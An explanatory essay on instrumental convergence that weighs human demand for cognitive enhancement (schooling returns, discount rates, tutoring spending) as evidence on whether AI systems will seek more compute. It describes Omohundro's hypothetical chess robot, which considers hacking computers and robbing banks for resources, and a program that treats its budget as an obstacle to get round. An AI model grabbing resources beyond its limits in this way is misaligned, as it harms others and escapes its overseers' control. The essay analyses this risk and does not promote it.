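# Does the human demand for cognitive enhancement predict whether AI systems will seek more compute?

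## What is claimed about AI and compute, and why people look like a counterexample

Cognitive enhancement is any change that lets an agent reason, learn, remember or decide better. An agent is anything that chooses actions to reach a goal, such as a person, an animal, a firm or an artificial intelligence (AI) system. A clerk can enhance her cognition by learning a second language or by keeping an appointments diary. Since the 2000s, several writers on the dangers of AI have argued that almost any capable AI system would seek cognitive enhancement. In particular, it would seek more compute, which is the processing power a program uses, measured in chips, operations or running time. They reason that better thinking helps with nearly every task, so an agent with nearly any goal has a reason to think better.

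People also have goals, and thinking well helps them achieve most of them. They are also the only highly capable agents with a long record of behaviour. If the argument holds for agents in general, it should hold for people, yet plenty of people show little interest in improving their thinking. The implications for AI systems depend on why people hold back.

### Final goals, instrumental goals and convergence

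A final goal is one that an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is one that it wants because it helps to reach another goal. A gardener, for example, wants roses for their own sake and a spade to grow them. When we say that an AI system "wants" something, we mean that it acts as though it had that goal, whatever goes on inside it.

Bostrom (2012) argued in *The Superintelligent Will* that nearly any level of intelligence could be combined with nearly any final goal, so an observer cannot infer a system's aims from its intelligence. A brilliant machine might care only about counting the grains of sand on one island. The observer could still predict a system's behavior by trusting that its designers gave it the goals they intended or, if engineers copied it from a human brain, by expecting human motives. Without either kind of knowledge, the observer can ask what would be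 useful whatever the system's goal is.

Bostrom calls such useful things convergent when getting them would make an agent more likely to succeed, across many different final goals and in many different circumstances. His instrumental convergence thesis is that many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them. He uses tax returns as a human example. Hardly anyone cares about filing one for its own sake, but not filing causes trouble that gets in the way of most other things people care about.

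The five convergent goals he lists are survival, goal preservation, cognitive enhancement, better technology and more resources. An agent has reason to preserve its present final goals because a successor with other goals would not pursue them. For the same reason, a committed vegetarian might refuse a harmless pill that would make her crave meat.

Cognitive enhancement is on the list because gains in rationality and intelligence tend to improve an agent's decisions, and better decisions make the agent more likely to get what it wants. Decision theorists have made this point exact for information. They define the value of a piece of information as the expected result of the best decision made with it, minus the expected result of the best decision made without it. Suppose a walker thinks rain and sunshine are equally likely, and counts carrying an umbrella as a loss of 1 and getting soaked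 as a loss of 4. Without a forecast, he does best to carry the umbrella and lose 1, because leaving it at home would lose him 2 on average. With a perfect forecast, he carries it only on wet days and loses 0.5 on average, so the forecast is worth 0.5 to him. A forecast that would never change what he does is worth nothing, but a forecast can't have negative value, because he can always ignore it.

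The model suggests that no sensible agent would refuse more knowledge. Bostrom warns that it leaves things out, such as agents who value knowing (or not knowing) for its own sake. The calculation above also assumes the forecast is free, and at a price of 0.6 the walker does better without it. Bostrom accepts that an agent may decline enhancement when it takes too many resources or when reliable advisers make it unnecessary. He expects an agent to place a "very high instrumental value" on cognitive enhancement in one special case, when it has fairly unbounded goals and a chance of becoming the first superintelligence.

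### From better thinking to more compute

Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher, had drawn up a similar list some years earlier in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007). He argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to improve themselves, protect themselves and acquire resources. He called these tendencies drives because they "will be present unless explicitly counteracted".

Omohundro's running example is a robot whose only goal is to win chess games against good players. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) applies the example directly to compute. The robot needs computational resources to run its algorithms, and it could use money for chess books and tutors, so it develops the subgoals of getting more computing power and more money. Its goal gives no weight to law or to other people, so its options include breaking into computers and robbing banks. The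 robot also has reason to make its search algorithms more efficient, because it has to make an improvement only once but benefits from it for as long as it runs.

A modest goal does not clearly limit how much compute an AI would seek. Bostrom imagines an agent whose only aim is to make 32 paperclips. Having made them, it could use spare resources to check the count again and again. Each check is worth less than the one before, but the agent keeps checking, and keeps acquiring the means to check, as long as it has nothing better to do and checking doesn't require giving up anything it cares about. The conclusion depends heavily on this last condition.

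No experiment or proof has settled whether AI systems will seek more compute. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares restate Omohundro's claim as an incentive to acquire computing power and other resources. They find the arguments intuitively compelling but "primarily philosophical". Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that most AI systems able to improve themselves would have good reason not to.

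More compute is only one way for an agent to think better. Internal enhancement changes the agent itself, as a course in statistics changes a student. External cognition is thinking or remembering done outside the agent, in notes (such as a shopping list), other people, institutions or machines. For an AI system, the obvious internal enhancement is retraining, which changes the system's parameters and can change its goals as well as its abilities. Engineers can also leave the parameters unchanged and let the system run longer or on more chips. The compute a trained system uses on a task is called test-time compute, to distinguish it from the compute used to train it.

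### Drives, prices and limited thinkers

Bostrom disliked Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggested to him a felt urge that willpower may or may not resist. People fill in tax returns, but nobody would say they have a drive to do so. The word is still useful if it is kept separate from demand. A drive is how strongly an agent is disposed to seek something, regardless of its current price. Demand is how much of it the agent buys or works for at a given price. A hungry traveller who walks past a twenty-dollar airport sandwich has a strong drive to eat but no demand for the sandwich at that price.

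A bounded agent is one that must spend time, energy or money to think. A shopper, for example, may take the first decent toothpaste on the shelf because comparing all forty would take the whole afternoon. Every real agent is bounded. Omohundro grants that a real system can only approximate perfect rationality, since working out the expected result of every possible action would take more computation than it has.

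The dispute over people also depends on the choice of a reference class, the group of known cases used to predict a new one. A couple who guess the cost of a new kitchen from what their neighbours paid are using the neighbours' kitchens as a reference class. Humans may not be a fair reference class for AI systems, but writers on both sides of the argument have treated them as evidence.

### Omohundro's appeal to human self-improvement

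Omohundro thought the example of humans supported his case. In the 2007 paper he noted that writing on self-improvement goes back to at least 2500 BC and that people have devised many techniques for it, including cognitive behavioural therapy, hypnosis and neuro-linguistic programming (methods said to change behaviour through language). He also noted the wide variety of drugs and exercises for physical improvement.

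In his *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a ten-minute presentation from March 2008, Omohundro also claimed that self-improvement is "in some sense a force of nature" and gave the $8 billion human self-improvement industry as the example. (The paper has $8.5 billion.) He concluded that designers who try to stop AI systems from improving themselves will fail, because a capable system will treat any barrier as one more problem to solve, so designers should make sure that self-improving systems behave well.

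The $8 billion figure is a weak measure of how much people want better minds. Market researchers count weight-loss programmes, life coaches and motivational speakers in that industry, and losing weight does not make people reason better. The sum is also small, at less than $30 a head for the roughly 300 million people in the United States at the time, or little more than a dollar a head worldwide. The industry does show that some people will pay to change themselves, but Omohundro's thesis is about nearly all sufficiently advanced systems, so we would also want to know about the people who buy nothing.

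In the same passage, Omohundro wrote that people do not yet understand their own mental "machine code" and have only a limited ability to change their hardware. He took the variety of techniques they have developed despite these limits as a sign of how strong the urge to self-improve must be. On that account, people spend little on cognitive enhancement because little that works is for sale.

### People as a test case against the thesis

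Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014) drew the opposite conclusion from the human evidence in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*. They assessed five well-known predictions about AI, including Omohundro's. Armstrong also posted the part on Omohundro to a web forum as *AI prediction case study 5*, and readers there argued over it.

They split Omohundro's thesis into a weak claim, that an AI system of generic design could end up with these drives, and a strong claim, that it very probably would. They accept the weak claim because the chess machine gets better at its goal at each step and its behaviour stays consistent with its original programming. For some predictions, an analyst can test a strong claim by asking whether it would have held if history had gone differently. A philosophical argument can't be tested this way, so the three authors looked for counterexamples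 among people.

The argument is that AI systems could have any motivation a human has, so if drives towards rationality and power arise in agents almost regardless of motivation, they should arise in people. Armstrong and colleagues find that by and large they do not. People do not maximise expected utility, which would mean weighing every outcome by its probability and value and always choosing the best option. The nearest case they can think of is the financial trader, and then only at work. People seldom try to become more rational. Some avoid it on principle, like the Puritan John Cotton, who warned that "the more learned and witty you bee", the fitter you are to do Satan's work. Others give up mental ability for pleasure, and here the paper cites a medical study of brain shrinkage in alcoholics. Many reject high-powered careers.

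Some people want to improve themselves, as Omohundro said. But the authors reply that if these people are evidence for his thesis, then people who don't want to improve themselves must be evidence against it, unless his idea of self-improvement is too narrow. They conclude that the strong claim needs a hidden assumption that either generic superintelligent AI systems would differ in motivation from a large part of the human race, or ordinary people raised to superintelligence would develop the same drives. They find this potentially plausible but note that Omohundro's paper offers no real evidence for it.

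They also suggest why the pressure to become rational might be weak. Omohundro relied on the economic result that an agent with inconsistent preferences can be exploited. But in practice people fall for extended warranties and marketing gimmicks without losing their money over and over, so an AI system that lost as little might be under equally little pressure to change. Even so, the authors think Omohundro's thesis is valuable as a simplified model, like supply and demand curves. A designer who believes that a particular system will not behave as Omohundro describes can be asked to explain why.

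The human examples vary in strength. Cotton warned against learning because he cared most about salvation and thought learning endangered it. Given those beliefs, he was protecting a final goal, and Bostrom's version of the thesis allows for such agents. Someone who turns down a demanding career may simply prefer free evenings to money, and a forum commenter who was otherwise sympathetic to the paper conceded that this is not a failure to pursue one's goals. Drinking is a more interesting example, but another reader objected that any agent should give up an instrumental good for a final one when the exchange is favourable, just as someone who wants to earn money may spend it on a holiday in Tahiti. That objection is fair, but it doesn't account for the observation that people seldom try to become more rational even when they have no pleasure to give up for it.

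A commenter in the forum discussion offered a rival explanation for that observation, which is that people are choosing sensibly under constraints that hardly any AI system would face. Learning takes up years in which a person could be earning. Lives are short, and productive lives are shorter because mental powers decline from around the age of 40 or 50. People also discount the future steeply, at rates the commenter put at rarely less than 5 per cent a year and often above 10, so a benefit that arrives in twenty years counts for little today. The commenter did not test any of these considerations against what people actually do.

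The human record therefore has two possible explanations. People may have a weak drive to think better, in which case at least one kind of highly capable agent lacks the strong drive that Omohundro and Bostrom expect of machines. Or people may have a drive of ordinary strength but be deterred by the drawbacks of enhancement, in which case their restraint is a poor guide to how a system that can add hardware cheaply would behave.

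## When buying little enhancement shows a weak drive and when it shows a high price

A weak drive and a high price can lead to the same purchases. Suppose two neighbours turn down an evening course in accounting, one because she has no use for it and the other because he works nights. The college then puts free recordings of the lectures online. The night worker watches them and his neighbour doesn't, so an onlooker can now tell that he wanted the course and she didn't.

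Refusing an enhancement is good evidence of a weak drive if the enhancement works, the agent knows this, the price is low, and taking it would not damage something the agent values more. John Cotton's warning against learning does not meet the last condition, because he thought learning endangered the soul. In many other refusals, the price is not low.

### Bostrom's reasons for declining enhancement

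Bostrom gives several reasons why an intelligent agent might prefer to stay as it is. One is that knowledge and intelligence take time and effort to acquire and then use storage and processing. His example is the larva of the sea squirt, a marine animal. The larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain, since it has less to work out once it stops moving. The larva doesn't reason about this, but the example shows that a brain can be worth maintaining at one stage of life and not at the next.

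An agent with reliable expert advice may also have little need for knowledge of its own, just as a patient with a good doctor doesn't need a medical degree. A summary of the argument published by IEET, a think tank on the ethics of new technology, notes that humans delegate their thinking all the time, and that this is one of the reasons they are building AI. The patient still wants good medical thinking and pays for it, but counting only the courses she took would miss most of her demand because she meets it through her doctor.

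Some knowledge is useless to the agent. Bostrom illustrates this with the "Dutch book", a set of bets that exploits inconsistent beliefs. Suppose a man believes there is a 60 per cent chance of rain tomorrow and a 60 per cent chance that it will stay dry. A bookmaker sells him two tickets for 60 cents each, one that pays $1 if it rains and one that pays $1 if it stays dry. Both prices seem fair to him, but he has paid $1.20 and will collect $1 whatever the weather. Bostrom argues that an agent who expects to meet no clever bookmakers, or who never bets, loses little by keeping such inconsistencies and saves the effort of correcting them, although some writers conclude that any rational agent has a strong reason to remove them.

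This reason applies less to general abilities than to particular facts. Knowing medieval tax law helps with very few decisions, but a better memory helps with most. Extra compute is also general, because a program can use it for whatever task comes next.

An agent may also value ignorance for its own sake. A reader of detective novels doesn't want a friend to tell her who the murderer is, even though the information is free and accurate. Her final goal includes not knowing, so the information would harm her at any price.

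Knowledge can also hurt an agent when others know that the agent has it. A bank clerk who plainly doesn't know the combination to the safe is safer than one who does, because robbers gain nothing by threatening that clerk. The usual proof that information never has negative value doesn't cover such cases because, as Bostrom notes, it assumes that agents cannot observe one another's internal states. Commitments, signals and other people's wishes can give an agent similar reasons to know less.

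Bostrom says that each of these reasons often applies to people. He thinks that committing oneself, sending signals and satisfying other people's wishes about what one knows often matter more to people than simply understanding more. If he is right, enhancement could be a convergent goal even though many people are indifferent to it. But he does not estimate how much of that indifference his reasons explain. The thesis allows so many exceptions that almost any refusal of enhancement can be made to fit it, so the reasons need to be tested against people's actual circumstances.

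### What people give up to learn

The commenter under *AI prediction case study 5* attributed people's restraint to short working lives, steep discounting and the opportunity cost of learning, which is the value of what they could have done with the time instead.

Most of the cost of an American college degree is opportunity cost. In *Is College Still Worth It?* (Liberty Street Economics, 2025), Jaison Abel and Richard Deitz of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York put the cost of a four-year degree at about $180,000 in 2024. About $30,000 was tuition and other direct costs after grants and aid, and the other $150,000 was the wages a typical high school graduate would have earned in those four years. A scholarship that covered all the direct costs would therefore leave about five-sixths of the total.

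The same degree costs a slower student much more. Liberty Street Economics' *When College Might Not Be Worth It* (2025) gives a total cost of $272,000 for a student who takes five years and $364,000 for one who takes six. Most of the increase is the graduate wages that late finishers miss, and they also lose a year or two of work experience. The financial return is about 12.5 per cent a year for a typical graduate who finishes on time, but falls to about 9 per cent for one who takes five years and 7 per cent for one who takes six.

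The price can also fall. Colleges were not teaching any better during the pandemic, but Liberty Street Economics found that the return to college had risen, largely because high unemployment meant students gave up less by not working. The same analysis estimated that taking a gap year first would cost students a quarter of that return.

The commenter had also read that people who stop at a master's degree have the highest lifetime income, because a doctorate takes too long. Later evidence supports the part about time. Benjamin, Miloucheva and Vigezzi (2025), in *The Opportunity Cost of a PhD*, used linked administrative and census records and found that Canadian PhD graduates earn significantly less than their peers early in their careers. For Britain, LSE's *What counts for more in the UK job market* (2023) estimated that a PhD holder needs at least 10 years to make up the lost earnings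 and fees, and that science and engineering graduates may need more than 20. That calculation covers a working life of 36 years, so a doctorate can still pay for itself. The claim about lifetime income may therefore be too strong, but someone who dislikes waiting has a good reason to stop at the master's.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported on a study, co-written by the Yale economist Joseph Altonji, in which popular American graduate degrees such as social work and psychology may have a zero or negative financial return after their full cost. Turning down such a degree on financial grounds does not show a weak drive to think better.

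All these figures measure earnings, though, which are only a rough guide to how well people think. A social worker may reason better after her degree and be paid no more for it. A degree may also raise pay partly because employers take it as a sign of ability the graduate already had, and Abel and Deitz call the size of that effect an open question. If it is large, people buy schooling for reasons that have little to do with thinking better, and enrolment overstates the drive for cognitive enhancement.

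### A worked example: one year of study

An invented example shows how much short careers and impatience can raise the price of learning. A woman has 40 working years left and produces one unit of output in each. If she spends the first year studying instead, she will produce a fraction g more in each of the other 39. How large must g be to make up for the lost year of output?

If she discounts the future at a rate r, a gain of g that arrives t years from now is worth g/(1+r)^t to her today. The 39 gains together are worth g × (1 − (1+r)^−39)/r. Setting this equal to the one unit she gives up, we get the break-even gain:

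g = r / (1 − (1+r)^−39)

If she doesn't discount at all, the break-even gain is 1/39, or about 2.6 per cent. The table gives it at other discount rates, and for someone with only 10 working years left who would spend one of them studying.

| Discount rate per year | Gain needed with 40 working years | Gain needed with 10 working years left |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.6% | 11.1% |
| 5% | 5.9% | 14.1% |
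| 10% | 10.2% | 17.4% |
| 33% | 33.0% | 35.7% |

Suppose the course would raise her output by 8 per cent. At 25, with a discount rate of 5 per cent, she should take it. Her equally able twin, who discounts at 10 per cent, should not. If the first sister waits until she has ten working years left, she should refuse it too. She wants to do well at her work just as much at both ages, and the course is the same, but her decision changes.

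The table also shows that the commenter's reasons overlap. A short life matters a great deal to someone who is patient or old, but much less to a young person who discounts the future, because she gives little weight to distant years anyway. A career that went on for ever would lower the break-even gain only from 5.9 to 5.0 per cent at a 5 per cent discount rate, and from 10.2 to 10.0 per cent at a 10 per cent rate. Fading knowledge has a larger effect. If the gain shrinks by 3 per cent a year after her first year back at work, the young woman with the 5 per cent rate needs an initial gain of about 8.4 per cent, and the course is no longer worth taking.

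### How impatient people are

Experiments suggest that the commenter's discount rates, of 5 to 10 per cent or more, were if anything too low. Matousek, Havranek and Irsova (2021), in *Individual discount rates*, combined laboratory and field experiments, which typically ask people to choose between a smaller reward soon and a larger one later. After they corrected for journals' preference for publishing expected results, the mean rate was 33 per cent a year. At that rate, the woman in the example would need a course that made her a third more productive.

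Rates vary widely around that average. Matousek and colleagues found that people are less patient about health than about money, that laboratory and field results differ systematically, and that results depend on whether the subjects are students. A rate measured with small sums of money may be a poor guide to a decision about a career.

College attendance gives a reason to doubt that the 33 per cent discount rate found in experiments is a good guide to how people invest in their minds. The typical return on a degree is 12.5 per cent, which is the discount rate at which its costs and benefits balance. Anyone who discounts at 33 per cent should refuse college on financial grounds, even if she is sure to be a typical graduate. Yet Abel and Deitz note that attendance has grown over the past few decades. Either people are more patient about careers than they are in experiments, or many go to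 college for something other than the pay. In both cases, extreme impatience can't be the whole explanation for how little people invest in their minds.

Impatience also matters only when the payment comes long before the benefit. A student pays in her twenties and benefits over the next forty years. A program that buys more compute for a task may pay and benefit within the hour. At a discount rate of 33 per cent a year, an hour's delay reduces the value of the result by about 0.003 per cent, so discounting would give even a very impatient program almost no reason to hold back. Bostrom makes a related point about an AI system that is expanding into space. Discounting makes the resources it would gain in the far future nearly worthless today, but it shrinks the future cost of getting them by about the same factor, so it gives the system no reason to stop.

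### Giving up ability for pleasure

Armstrong and colleagues had cited heavy drinkers, and the forum replied that an agent may sensibly trade an instrumental good for a final one. This is correct as a point of logic, since an agent that never gave up any thinking power for anything else would be treating thinking power as its final goal. But the reply can be used to explain away too much, because whatever someone gives up her mental abilities for, a defender of the thesis can say that she must have valued it more. The reply works in a particular case only if the exchange is a good one by the agent's own standards.

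Research on present bias suggests that some of these exchanges are not. Present bias is an extra preference for whatever is available immediately, on top of ordinary discounting. Economists express it as a number, β, that multiplies the value of everything that is not immediate. A β of 1 means no bias. Cheung, Tymula and Wang, in *A meta-analysis of quasi-hyperbolic discounting*, pooled the published estimates and found a β of 0.938 for money and 0.750 for other rewards. The bias for effort was between the bias for money and the bias for rewards such as food and drink.

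Suppose a man values a night's drinking at 8 and a clear head the next morning at 10. A week beforehand, both are in the future, so he multiplies both by 0.75, compares 6 with 7.5, and plans to stay sober. On the night itself, the drinking is immediate and counts as 8, while the clear head still counts as 7.5, so he drinks. He would have rejected this choice a week earlier, and he may well regret it a day later.

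It would be odd to call that a favourable trade, or to say the drinker had no drive to keep a clear head, since he planned to keep one. The drive was strong enough to shape his plan but too weak to make him follow it on the night. He is therefore a weak example for either side of the dispute over AI. He doesn't show that capable agents are indifferent to their mental abilities, and he doesn't behave like the consistent agent in Omohundro's and Bostrom's arguments. Those arguments give no reason to expect present bias in an AI system, although a system that learned from human behaviour might pick it up.

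### A worked example: one program, two tasks

The second example, also with invented numbers, is a program that can buy compute for its current task. It starts with one unit. Each doubling of its compute raises its chance of completing the task by 5 percentage points. The first doubling costs $1, the second $2, the third $4, and so on, because each doubling requires as many new units as the program already has. The program buys a doubling whenever the expected gain is worth more than the cost.

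Suppose completing the task is worth $100. Each doubling raises the chance of success by five percentage points, so it is worth $5. The program buys the doublings that cost $1, $2 and $4, which takes it to 8 units, but not the next, which costs $8. It has spent $7 and raised its chance of success by 15 percentage points.

If the same program has a task worth $1,000, five points are worth $50. The program keeps buying up to and including the doubling that costs $32, then stops at 64 units because the next doubling costs $64. It has spent $63 and gained 30 points. A tenfold fall in the price of compute would have the same effect as the higher stake, taking the program to 64 units on the $100 task as well.

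An observer who saw only the first purchase might conclude that the program has little appetite for compute. An observer who saw only the second might call it greedy. Its rule for deciding is the same in both, and what it buys depends on the ratio between the value of the task and the price of compute. The same caution applies to people. A shopkeeper who won't spend an afternoon learning to use a spreadsheet to save $20 might spend a month on it to save the shop. (Real programs need not gain at a steady rate, and no chance of success can go above 100 per cent, so the pattern in the example has to break down at some point.)

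The example doesn't show that the program would pursue the task beyond its limits. Whoever set the task decided that it was worth $100 or $1,000, and the program only compares that value with the price of compute. A heating controller that runs harder when electricity is cheap also responds to price, but that gives us no reason to expect it to steal electricity. Suppose one program treats its budget as part of its goal, and another treats it as an obstacle that it cannot yet get round. Both would buy 8 units for the $100 task, and their purchases would look identical until the second found a way to get compute without paying. Omohundro's chess robot, which considers robbing banks because nothing in its goal forbids it, is of the second kind.

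### When the stake has no ceiling

In Bostrom's special case, where an agent has fairly unbounded goals and a chance of becoming the first superintelligence (a mind that far exceeds any human's), enhancement would be worth far more than the resources it required. A goal is unbounded if more resources always let the agent achieve more of it, as with making as many paperclips as possible. Enhancement would be worth so much because such an agent could gain a decisive advantage over all others and shape the long-term future to suit its goal.

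Both conditions matter. If an agent with an unbounded goal arrives late, its rivals may already have taken everything within reach, so a better mind brings it much less. An agent that could be first but wants only to translate one novel would gain little from controlling the future. In the example of the program with two tasks, the special case is a task so valuable that almost any price for compute is worth paying.

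Even a small benefit is enough to produce heavy demand if the price falls to zero, as with Bostrom's agent that wants only 32 paperclips. An AI system might therefore seek a great deal of compute either because it has a vast goal or because compute has become nearly free to it, and the two cases would call for different precautions. A designer could address the first by giving the system a limited goal, but in the second the goal would also have to penalize using resources.

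Nobody has been able to gain control of the future by studying, and studying takes time even when the course is free. People also live among others of roughly equal ability. Bostrom accepts that an agent may not find it worthwhile to invest in getting more resources if it competes with others of similar powers or has no easy way to acquire them. He is discussing material resources, but the point applies equally well to an adult deciding whether to go back to university.

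Outside the special case, the thesis is much less secure. The draft paper *Instrumental Convergence?* concludes that if an agent's desires were picked at random, we should not think it more likely than not that she would choose to promote her own cognitive enhancement. Even an agent that would benefit from enhancement may not pursue it. The human record, including who buys self-help books and who ignores them, is therefore evidence of how ordinary agents respond to ordinary prices, but not of how an agent with an unbounded goal and a real chance of being first would behave.

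## Evidence from schooling

Schooling is the largest investment people make in internal enhancement. Children spend years on it, and governments, parents and students pay for it in taxes, fees and lost wages. If people have a strong drive to think better, it should be visible in their choices about schooling. But paying for school is evidence of that drive only if the buyer wants a better mind, and refusing school is evidence against it only if school does improve minds.

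### Whether school raises intelligence

Adults who stayed in school longer score higher on intelligence tests. School may have raised their scores, or children who score well may stay longer. Researchers can't assign years of school at random, so they look for natural experiments, in which a law or date happened to have a similar effect.

Norway provided one when it raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine between 1955 and 1972. Some districts made the change years before others, more or less at random. Researchers could therefore compare young men with and without the extra schooling, using a test they took on entering military service at 19. *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability* gives the result as 3.7 IQ points for each extra year. (The IQ scale has an average of 100, and about two-thirds of people score between 85 and 115.)

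A law like Norway's affects only the pupils who would otherwise have left school earlier, so researchers divide the rise in average scores by the rise in average schooling. If a law adds half a year of school on average and scores go up by one point, the estimated effect of a full year is two points. The calculation assumes that the law affected scores only by keeping pupils in school.

Other studies use the birthday cut-off for starting school, which can put two children born a few days apart in different grades, with a year's difference in schooling and almost none in age. In one such study of more than 12,000 Israeli children, a year of school raised test scores about twice as much as a year of growing older. University attendance usually doesn't depend on a law or cut-off, so researchers compare people who had the same test scores in childhood but studied for different lengths of time.

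In *How much does education improve intelligence?*, Ritchie and Tucker-Drob (2018) pooled 142 results from all these methods, covering more than 600,000 people. The table's last column shows their estimates, adjusted for the possibility that journals favor striking results.

| Method | IQ points per extra year | After allowing for publication bias |
|---|---|---|
| Same earlier score, different years of study | 1.2 | 1.1 |
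| Changes in compulsory schooling | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| Birthday cut-offs | 5.2 | 4.2 |

The largest figure is the least useful for judging adults. It comes from children of about 10, and Ritchie and Tucker-Drob found no study that followed such gains into adulthood. It also partly reflects what teachers had just taught, since a year of school in the birthday studies added 6.2 points on tests of reading, arithmetic and science but 3.8 points on other tests.

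The gains from changes in the law seem to last. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob estimated them at 1.7 points for people tested at 18 and 2.4 points for people tested at 71, a difference that could be due to chance. In studies that compared people with the same childhood score, however, the gain fell from 2.2 points at 18 to 0.5 at 83. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob still call education the "most consistent, robust, and durable method" yet found for raising intelligence.

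The estimate for university is probably too high. Suppose two ten-year-olds both score 110, but one was lucky. His true ability is lower than the other child's, so he is less likely to reach university. A researcher who treats the two as equally able will credit university with a difference that existed before either applied. Eriksson, Sorjonen and colleagues corrected for this in *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect* (2024), using data on 6,766 British people born in the same week of 1970. They also corrected for an adult test that was too crude to distinguish between people near the top. The estimated gain fell from 0.87 points per year of higher education to 0.42, and there were signs that most of it came in the first two years.

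At that rate, four years of university add about 1.7 points. The New York Fed estimates that college costs an American student $180,000, which works out to more than $100,000 a point. Students also learn subjects such as chemistry or law, which intelligence tests don't measure, so this figure overstates the price of the cognitive gain. The price is still high.

Newer studies support a lasting effect on skills. Cappellari, Checchi and Ovidi (2026), in *Schooling and adult cognitive skills*, used school reforms in 21 European countries and found that an extra year of schooling raised adults' numeracy and literacy by 0.2 to 0.25 standard deviations. On an IQ scale that would be 3 to 4 points, though IQ tests measure different things. They think schooling leads people into demanding jobs, which maintain and extend what they learned.

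Britain raised its school-leaving age from 15 to 16 in 1972, for everyone born on or after 1 September 1957. *The causal effects of education on adult health, mortality and income* gives evidence that the reform raised adults' scores on an intelligence test. Barcellos, Carvalho and colleagues (2026), in *Education reduces dementia incidence and mitigates genetic risk*, found fewer dementia diagnoses by the end of 2022 among people born just after the cut-off than among those born just before it. They are confident about the direction of the effect but not its size, because few people that young have dementia.

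Judd and Kievit (2025), in *No effect of additional education on long-term brain structure*, compared brain scans of people born on either side of the same date and found no difference. Within this group, people with more education did have a larger brain surface, consistent with earlier research, but the law had not caused that difference. Only about one participant in ten stayed in school longer because of the law, so any effect on them would barely have changed the average. Judd and Kievit suggest that any changes from the extra year may be too fine for an ordinary scanner to detect.

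Higher scores may reflect specific skills rather than a better general ability to reason. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob could not settle this because most of the studies they pooled used separate tests of separate skills. They also knew of no study that had tested whether the extra points improve people's work or health. Still, school appears to improve how well people think by a modest amount that varies with age and study method.

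### What a year of school is worth in pay

Economists usually estimate the return to schooling by comparing the wages of workers with similar experience and different years of education. In its standard form, the equation is

ln(wage) = a + r × (years of schooling) + b × (experience) + c × (experience)²

The number r is roughly the proportion by which each extra year of school raises pay. Psacharopoulos and Patrinos (2018), in *Returns to investment in education*, reviewed 1,120 estimates from 139 countries between 1950 and 2014 and found that r averaged about 9 per cent.

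A World Bank blog post compared this 9 per cent with the 2.4 per cent a year that investors had earned on American stocks and bonds over five decades. The comparison is loose because a 9 per cent rise in pay differs from a 9 per cent return on money spent. If a student gives up one year's wages, pays no fees and has 40 working years, a 9 per cent rise gives her a return of about 8.6 per cent a year, and fees would lower that return.

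Wage comparisons have the same weakness as raw comparisons of test scores, because able children and children of rich parents stay in school longer and might have earned more anyway. Changes in the law help here too. *Do dropouts drop out too soon?* (Oreopoulos, 2007) found that each extra year of compulsory schooling raised lifetime wealth by about 15 per cent. The students whom the law kept in school were also less likely to be unemployed, unhappy or in poor health later. Lifetime wealth and hourly pay are different measures, but this result doesn't suggest that the ordinary estimate of 9 per cent overstates the benefit of school, at least for pupils who wanted to leave.

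### Who leaves early, and why

The World Economic Forum's *This investment has an average 10% return* (2016) reports that average time at school has risen by more than three years worldwide since 1980. The return on schooling fell by only about 3.5 percentage points over the same period, so employers kept paying for educated workers even as these workers became much more common.

Much of that growth came from governments building schools and requiring attendance, so pupils who would leave if allowed are better evidence of what people want. Before Britain's 1972 reform, most pupils already stayed past 15 by choice, but earlier research cited by Judd and Kievit suggests that a quarter would have left a year sooner without the law. Barcellos and colleagues found that the reform raised the share staying by a smaller 14 percentage points, but their sample was volunteers for a medical study, who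 tend to be healthier and better off than the general population.

The wages students lost by staying in school seem too small to explain why so many left. In the 2003 version of his paper, Oreopoulos estimated that staying one more year raised the value of a student's lifetime income by more than ten times the earnings he gave up. By leaving, a boy who could earn $15,000 in that year would lose more than $150,000 of lifetime income in today's money.

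Some students hate school and may reasonably give up money to avoid it. The boy in the example would have to be willing to pay about $135,000 to avoid one more year. Perhaps a few would, but Oreopoulos concludes that disliking high school is unlikely on its own to explain why dropouts give up so much.

Impatience could explain more of the early school leaving. Suppose the gain arrives in equal amounts over 45 working years and the estimate of ten times used a discount rate of 3 per cent. The gain each year is then about 41 per cent of the lost earnings, and leaving makes sense only for pupils who discount the future at more than about 41 per cent a year. Matousek and colleagues found a lower average rate in experiments, 33 per cent, but rates vary a lot between people. Wages also rise with age, so the actual gains come later than this calculation assumes, and somewhat less impatient pupils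 might leave too.

A family that can't borrow may need a teenager's wages now, even if staying in school would eventually return ten times as much. Banks seldom lend against a 15-year-old's future pay. Oreopoulos's figures can't rule out this explanation, because they measure students' lifetime gains and leave out what their parents went without that year.

*Staying in School*, in Issues in Science and Technology, mentions a study in which 74 per cent of dropouts would have stayed if they could choose again. They may not have known what an extra year was worth, or they may have known and still preferred to have money sooner. Regret fits both explanations equally well, but it fits less well with a sensible choice given what they wanted. The exception is when a family could not borrow, because a dropout can then regret leaving and still believe there was no alternative.

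The evidence on compulsory schooling may also be out of date. *Would More Compulsory Schooling Help Disadvantaged Youth?* warns that past studies show gains only for students who would have dropped out many decades ago. When nearly everybody stays on, the few who still leave may have harder lives or get less from school than the many who left in 1960, so they could have better reasons for leaving than the old figures imply.

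### Tutoring races in South Korea

South Korean parents pay heavily for lessons on top of free schooling. Their spending on private tutoring rose from 18.2 trillion won in 2014 to 29.2 trillion (about $20 billion) in 2024, while the number of pupils fell by 18 per cent, according to The Korea Herald's *Elementary students fuel spike in private education spending*. Spending per pupil therefore nearly doubled, though inflation accounts for part of the rise. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Spending on private education jumps 60 percent over past decade* (2026) reported that families with at least two unmarried children spent 12.6 per cent of their monthly budget on private tutoring in the third quarter of 2025, more than on anything except food.

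Yonhap's *韓国の学校外教育費が5年ぶり減少 利用者は増加で格差懸念も* (2026) reports that South Korean spending on education outside school fell by 5.7 per cent in 2025 to 27.5 trillion won, the first fall in five years. The figures come from the latest official survey, which covered the parents of about 74,000 pupils. The share of pupils taking lessons fell from 80 per cent to 75.7 per cent, but average spending among those who still took them rose, reaching 793,000 won a month (about $550) for high school students.

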